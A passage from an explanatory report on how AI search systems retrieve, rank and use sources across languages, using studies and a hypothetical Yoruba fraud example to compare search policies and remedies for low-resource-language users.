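| Articles in any language, translated into English | 54 |

The 44% and 54% are averages of published scores, and the other figures are calculated from the gains Ranaldi and colleagues report. Llama 3 8B and Command-R, an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters, also scored higher each time the search was widened.

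Searching only in English worked about as well as searching only in the user's language, and searching in both worked better. Adding more languages usually helped a little more, though not for GPT-4o on one of the three question sets. For GPT-4o, searching in all languages instead of only the user's added 3.6 points in high-resource languages and 6.6 in low-resource ones. *On the Consistency of Multilingual Context Utilization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) also warns that searching only in a low-resource language can be nearly useless or even harmful, because the relevant information often exists only in other languages.

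These gains are probably larger than a resident of Odanla would see. The question sets were derived from English ones, so the answers tend to be in the larger editions of Wikipedia. The study's low-resource languages, such as Arabic and Thai, also have far more text than Yoruba. And few Wikipedia pages were written to defraud the reader.

*CORAL* (2026) also points out that pooling documents from all languages can return evidence that is on topic but does not fit the local institutions in the question. This can lead to substitution. For example, a question about land fees in Odanla might bring up a well-written English page about land fees in Kenya.

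### Matching a Twi question to an English page

A search across languages helps only if it ranks the right foreign-language page near the top. Many AI search systems use an embedding model to turn the question and every passage into lists of numbers, then pick the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. The model must therefore give similar numbers to a Twi question and an English passage that answers it.

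*MargEmbed-Akan* (Annan, Aziz and Moore, 2026) tested this with 1,221 questions that native speakers had written in Twi, a language of Ghana. For each question, the systems searched 5,357 English Wikipedia passages for the one that annotators had marked as containing the answer. A system earned 1 point for ranking that passage first, 0.63 for second, 0.5 for third and so on, with nothing below tenth place. The table gives average scores out of 100 for four of the eight systems.

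| Embedding model | Question in English | Question in Twi | Twi typed without ɛ and ɔ |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 86.2 | 53.4 | 53.0 |
| Google gemini-embedding-001 | 86.9 | 66.6 | 62.0 |
| AfriE5, adapted to African languages | 85.2 | 66.6 | 61.5 |
| MargEmbed-Akan | 84.7 | 71.5 | 69.5 |

The four systems score almost equally in English. In Twi, the OpenAI model loses 33 points and the Google model loses 20, so a system's English score is a poor guide to how well it will serve Twi speakers. The last column matters because many people type on keyboards that lack the two special letters.

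MargEmbed-Akan is Annan and colleagues' own remedy. They machine-translated about 35,500 English questions into Twi, then trained AfriE5 to rank English passages for each translation as it had ranked them for the original. They also included copies of the translations without Twi's special letters. The training took 34 minutes on one chip and did not clearly harm the model's English results. Something similar could probably be done for Yoruba at little cost.

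The English column also shows how each system would score if the question were translated perfectly, and every system scores higher in English than in Twi. In a 2023 test cited by Annan and colleagues, a direct search put the right passage in the top ten for 21% of Twi questions. This rose to 58% after machine translation and 67% after human translation. Translating the question first may therefore still be worthwhile, although Annan and colleagues did not test machine translation with the newer systems.

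Every question in this test had an answer in the collection, which was tiny compared with the web. The scores therefore measure ranking, and real searches would be harder. *AfrIFact* (2026) reports a larger drop in ten African languages, with search performance falling by roughly 50% to 70% when systems had to find relevant documents in other languages.

Agents that search repeatedly could try a second language when the first turns up little, but they may not. *CocoonBench* (2026) describes agents that can access the whole web but work only within the part their current search language exposes. It suggests having agents track which languages and sources they have covered.

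### Reading a page in another language

A model can still answer a question wrong when it is given the right page. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, da Silva and Eicher (2026) gave articles to GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 and asked questions about them. They changed only the language of the article and kept the questions and answers in English. The 150 articles came from the online library of Jehovah's Witnesses, which has human translations in many languages that other publishers neglect.

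The score, from 0 to 1, measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of a reference answer. On questions that required some inference, the models averaged 0.456 with the English article. Across 16 other languages, most of which have much less digital text, the average was 0.078 (17%) lower.

Most of this gap also appeared in Portuguese, which has plenty of text. Portuguese scored 0.061 below English, and the other 16 languages averaged only about 0.016 below Portuguese.

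Some of the Portuguese loss may come from the scoring, because the reference answers are in English. A model that reads the English article can reuse the expected words, while a model that reads the Portuguese one has to translate and may choose a synonym. But scoring probably doesn't explain the whole loss. When people compared pairs of answers without knowing which language the model had read, they preferred the answer based on the language with more resources in 62% of 138 clear choices.

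Results also differed widely between languages, despite the small average. Scores fell by 0.059 more in Ayacucho Quechua than in Portuguese, by 0.048 more in Aymara, and by 0.043 more in Fon, a language of Benin. In Swahili, they were 0.016 higher than in Portuguese. Yoruba was not among the languages tested.

In a side test, the models answered the same kind of questions without any article and scored 0.285. Supplying the article in English added 0.147, in Portuguese 0.087 and in Fon only 0.006. The test covered just 36 questions and four of the models, so the exact numbers mean little. But if models really gain almost nothing from a page in Fon, retrieving more Fon pages would hardly help Fon speakers. A false page in Fon might also have little influence on the models' answers.

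Models seem to have more trouble reading foreign-language sources than writing in a foreign language. *XRAG* (2025) gave GPT-4o questions with a mix of useful and distracting articles in several languages, then replaced one part at a time with its English version. Putting the question and the answer into English helped only a little. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026) kept the questions in English and spread the evidence over 12 languages. The four research agents it tested found less of the evidence, cited it less reliably and judged their own accuracy less well. They had trouble using the foreign-language evidence, separately from their trouble finding it.

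Translating the retrieved documents before the model reads them is a partial fix. In tests by Ranaldi and colleagues, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 2.5 points in high-resource languages and 3.7 in low-resource ones. It relies on good machine translation, which is hardest to get for low-resource languages, where the fix is most needed.

### When sources in two languages disagree

Retrieval can also find two pages that contradict each other. *Faux Polyglot* (Sharma, Murray and Xiao, 2024), a study from Johns Hopkins University, examined this using conflicting documents in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Arabic. The documents described a festival and a war that the researchers had invented so that no model could already know the facts.

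The researchers first tested eight embedding models. On average, 68% of the ten highest-ranked documents were in the language of the question, whereas an even split among five languages would be 20%. They then gave two documents to chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, and compared each answer with both documents.

| Type of question | Answer from the document in the question's language (%) | Answer from the document in another language (%) |
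|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42 | 30 |
| A fact on which the documents disagree | 35 | 12 |
| A fact that only one document contains | 41 | 40 |

The remaining answers drew on both documents or neither, and only 9% of all answers combined the two. Models readily used documents in other languages when the fact appeared nowhere else, but when the documents contradicted each other, they were about three times as likely to follow the one in the user's language. When neither document was in the language of the question, the models followed documents in languages with more text slightly more often, from 49% for English down to 40% for Arabic.

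The events were invented, so neither version was correct, and the study measures the models' preferences rather than their errors. Its models date from 2024 or earlier, but *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) also found that language affected which statement a model chose when contradictory statements were hidden in long texts. Different models had similar biases.

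English seems to be the main exception to the preference for the user's language. *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (2026) used a method that Park and Lee (2025) proposed in *Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems*. Software ranks documents for a question, translates the foreign ones into the question's language and ranks them again. If a document rises after translation, its original language had lowered its rank. Most foreign languages lowered a document's rank, but English hardly did.

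Citations show a similar pattern. In *Linguistic Nepotism*, Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2025) gave six open-weight models an English question, several relevant documents and a sentence supported by one of the documents, which the models had to name. When the researchers translated only that document, the share of correct citations fell by an average of 8 percentage points for Spanish, 18 for Bengali and 24 for Swahili. The fall for Swahili ranged from 12 points in Gemma 3 27B to 38 in the much smaller Aya 23 8B. In another test, with one relevant and one irrelevant document, models cited the irrelevant one more often if it was in English and the relevant one was not.

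Ki and colleagues interpret this as a preference for English. A simpler explanation is that the models understood the Swahili document less well and could not tell that it supported the sentence. In that case, instructing them to treat all languages equally would not help.

When the question was in another language, models cited correctly most often if the supporting document was also in that language. This is not necessarily a fault. *MLAIRE* (2026) notes that people prefer search results in the language they asked in, and a reader who knows only Yoruba can check only a Yoruba source.

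### A false page in Yoruba and a true one in English

In a variation on the earlier example, suppose that the only Yoruba page about Mrs Akinwonmi falsely claims that she has been dismissed and that residents must now pay a private agent. An English newspaper report correctly states that she is still in office. A resident asks in Yoruba whom to pay.

This example uses made-up assumptions to show how much the result depends on the search policy. The software always finds the Yoruba page if it searches in Yoruba, and finds the English report 70% of the time if it searches in English. A model that reads only one page repeats it. A model that reads both behaves as in the Johns Hopkins test of contradictory facts, with 35% of answers following the Yoruba page, 12% following the English one, and 53% giving both versions or neither.

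| Search policy | False answer (%) | Correct answer (%) | Both versions, or no answer from a source (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba only | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| English only | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| Both languages | 55 | 8 | 37 |

Searching both languages nearly halves the false answers. The model still gives a false answer in the 30% of cases where the search misses the English report, and in another 25% where it reads both pages but relies on the wrong one. If the model always reported a disagreement when it found one, false answers would fall to 30%.

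English-only search looks best because the English report is correct in the example. If the Yoruba page were correct and the English report false, English-only search would give a false answer 70% of the time, Yoruba-only search never would, and searching both would do so 8% of the time. If no English page exists, which is likely for a small town, English-only search finds nothing. A developer cannot know in advance which case applies, so searching both is the safer general policy, provided the model handles disagreements better than the models in the Johns Hopkins study did.

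Researchers could replace these assumptions with measurements by planting false pages in a closed collection and asking the same questions under each search policy. The multilingual studies covered here measured accuracy, ranking or preference, and none of them tested search policies on collections that included pages written to deceive.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

| Remedy | Status |
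|---|---|
| Searching several languages | Tested, improves accuracy |
| Training search models for a low-resource language | Tested, improves ranking |
| Curated official documents | Partly tested |
| Official statistical tables | Proposed |
| Source-quality ratings across languages | Proposed |
| Warnings about data voids or one-sided results | Proposed |
| Abstaining when the evidence is thin | Tested for answers from memory, proposed for multilingual search |
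| Paying for reliable local content | Proposed |

Besides widening the search, developers can train models to use the results. In *CroSearch-R1*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search in several rounds and to supplement or correct its evidence with documents in other languages. They report better answers from multilingual collections. Of the tested methods, this comes closest to what the resident of Odanla needs, but correcting an honest gap or mistake is easier than recognising a page designed to look official.

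A curated collection would keep out the fraudster's page. *A Comparative Study of Language Models for Khmer Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering* (2026) tested question answering over institutional documents in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, and warns that methods that work in English may behave differently in Khmer. A system that relies on such a collection can answer only from what officials have published, and where the government controls information, it would repeat the government's version. Afolabi and colleagues predicted that looking up official tables would help with Nigerian statistics, but no one has tested this yet. A test would be relatively easy because the questions, answers and source documents already exist.

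Source-quality ratings would help most with sites that many people read, because raters have reason to assess them. If the English report about Mrs Akinwonmi's job came from a small newspaper, both pages about her job might come from unrated sites, and a system that ignored such sites would exclude the accurate page as well as the false one.

Sharma and colleagues suggest drawing deliberately on sources in several languages and warning users whose questions invite a one-sided answer. They also want tools that show where information comes from, according to RealKM's *Are chatbots widening the digital language gap?* A warning about a data void could read, "I found only one page about this, and it is not from the land registry." It should be based on the number of independent sources rather than pages, or the property developer's forty articles would keep it from appearing.

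Abstention goes further, but a rule that required two sources would also suppress the genuine notice about the registrar, which appears on only one page. A rule based on the model's confidence could fail differently. The agents in *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* were worse at judging their own accuracy when the evidence was in other languages, so a threshold that developers set using English documents could let more errors through in Yoruba. For a payment or a land sale, it may be better to show the page, name its publisher and tell the resident to confirm at the registry.

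Paying local journalists or officials to publish reliable pages would address the shortage itself, and retrieval makes this cheaper than relying on training alone. With even one accurate Yoruba page about the registrar available, a preference for Yoruba sources would no longer favour the fraudster. Somebody would have to keep the page up to date, though, because a genuine notice with last year's fee or a former registrar's telephone number would also mislead people, and its official address would make them more likely to believe it.
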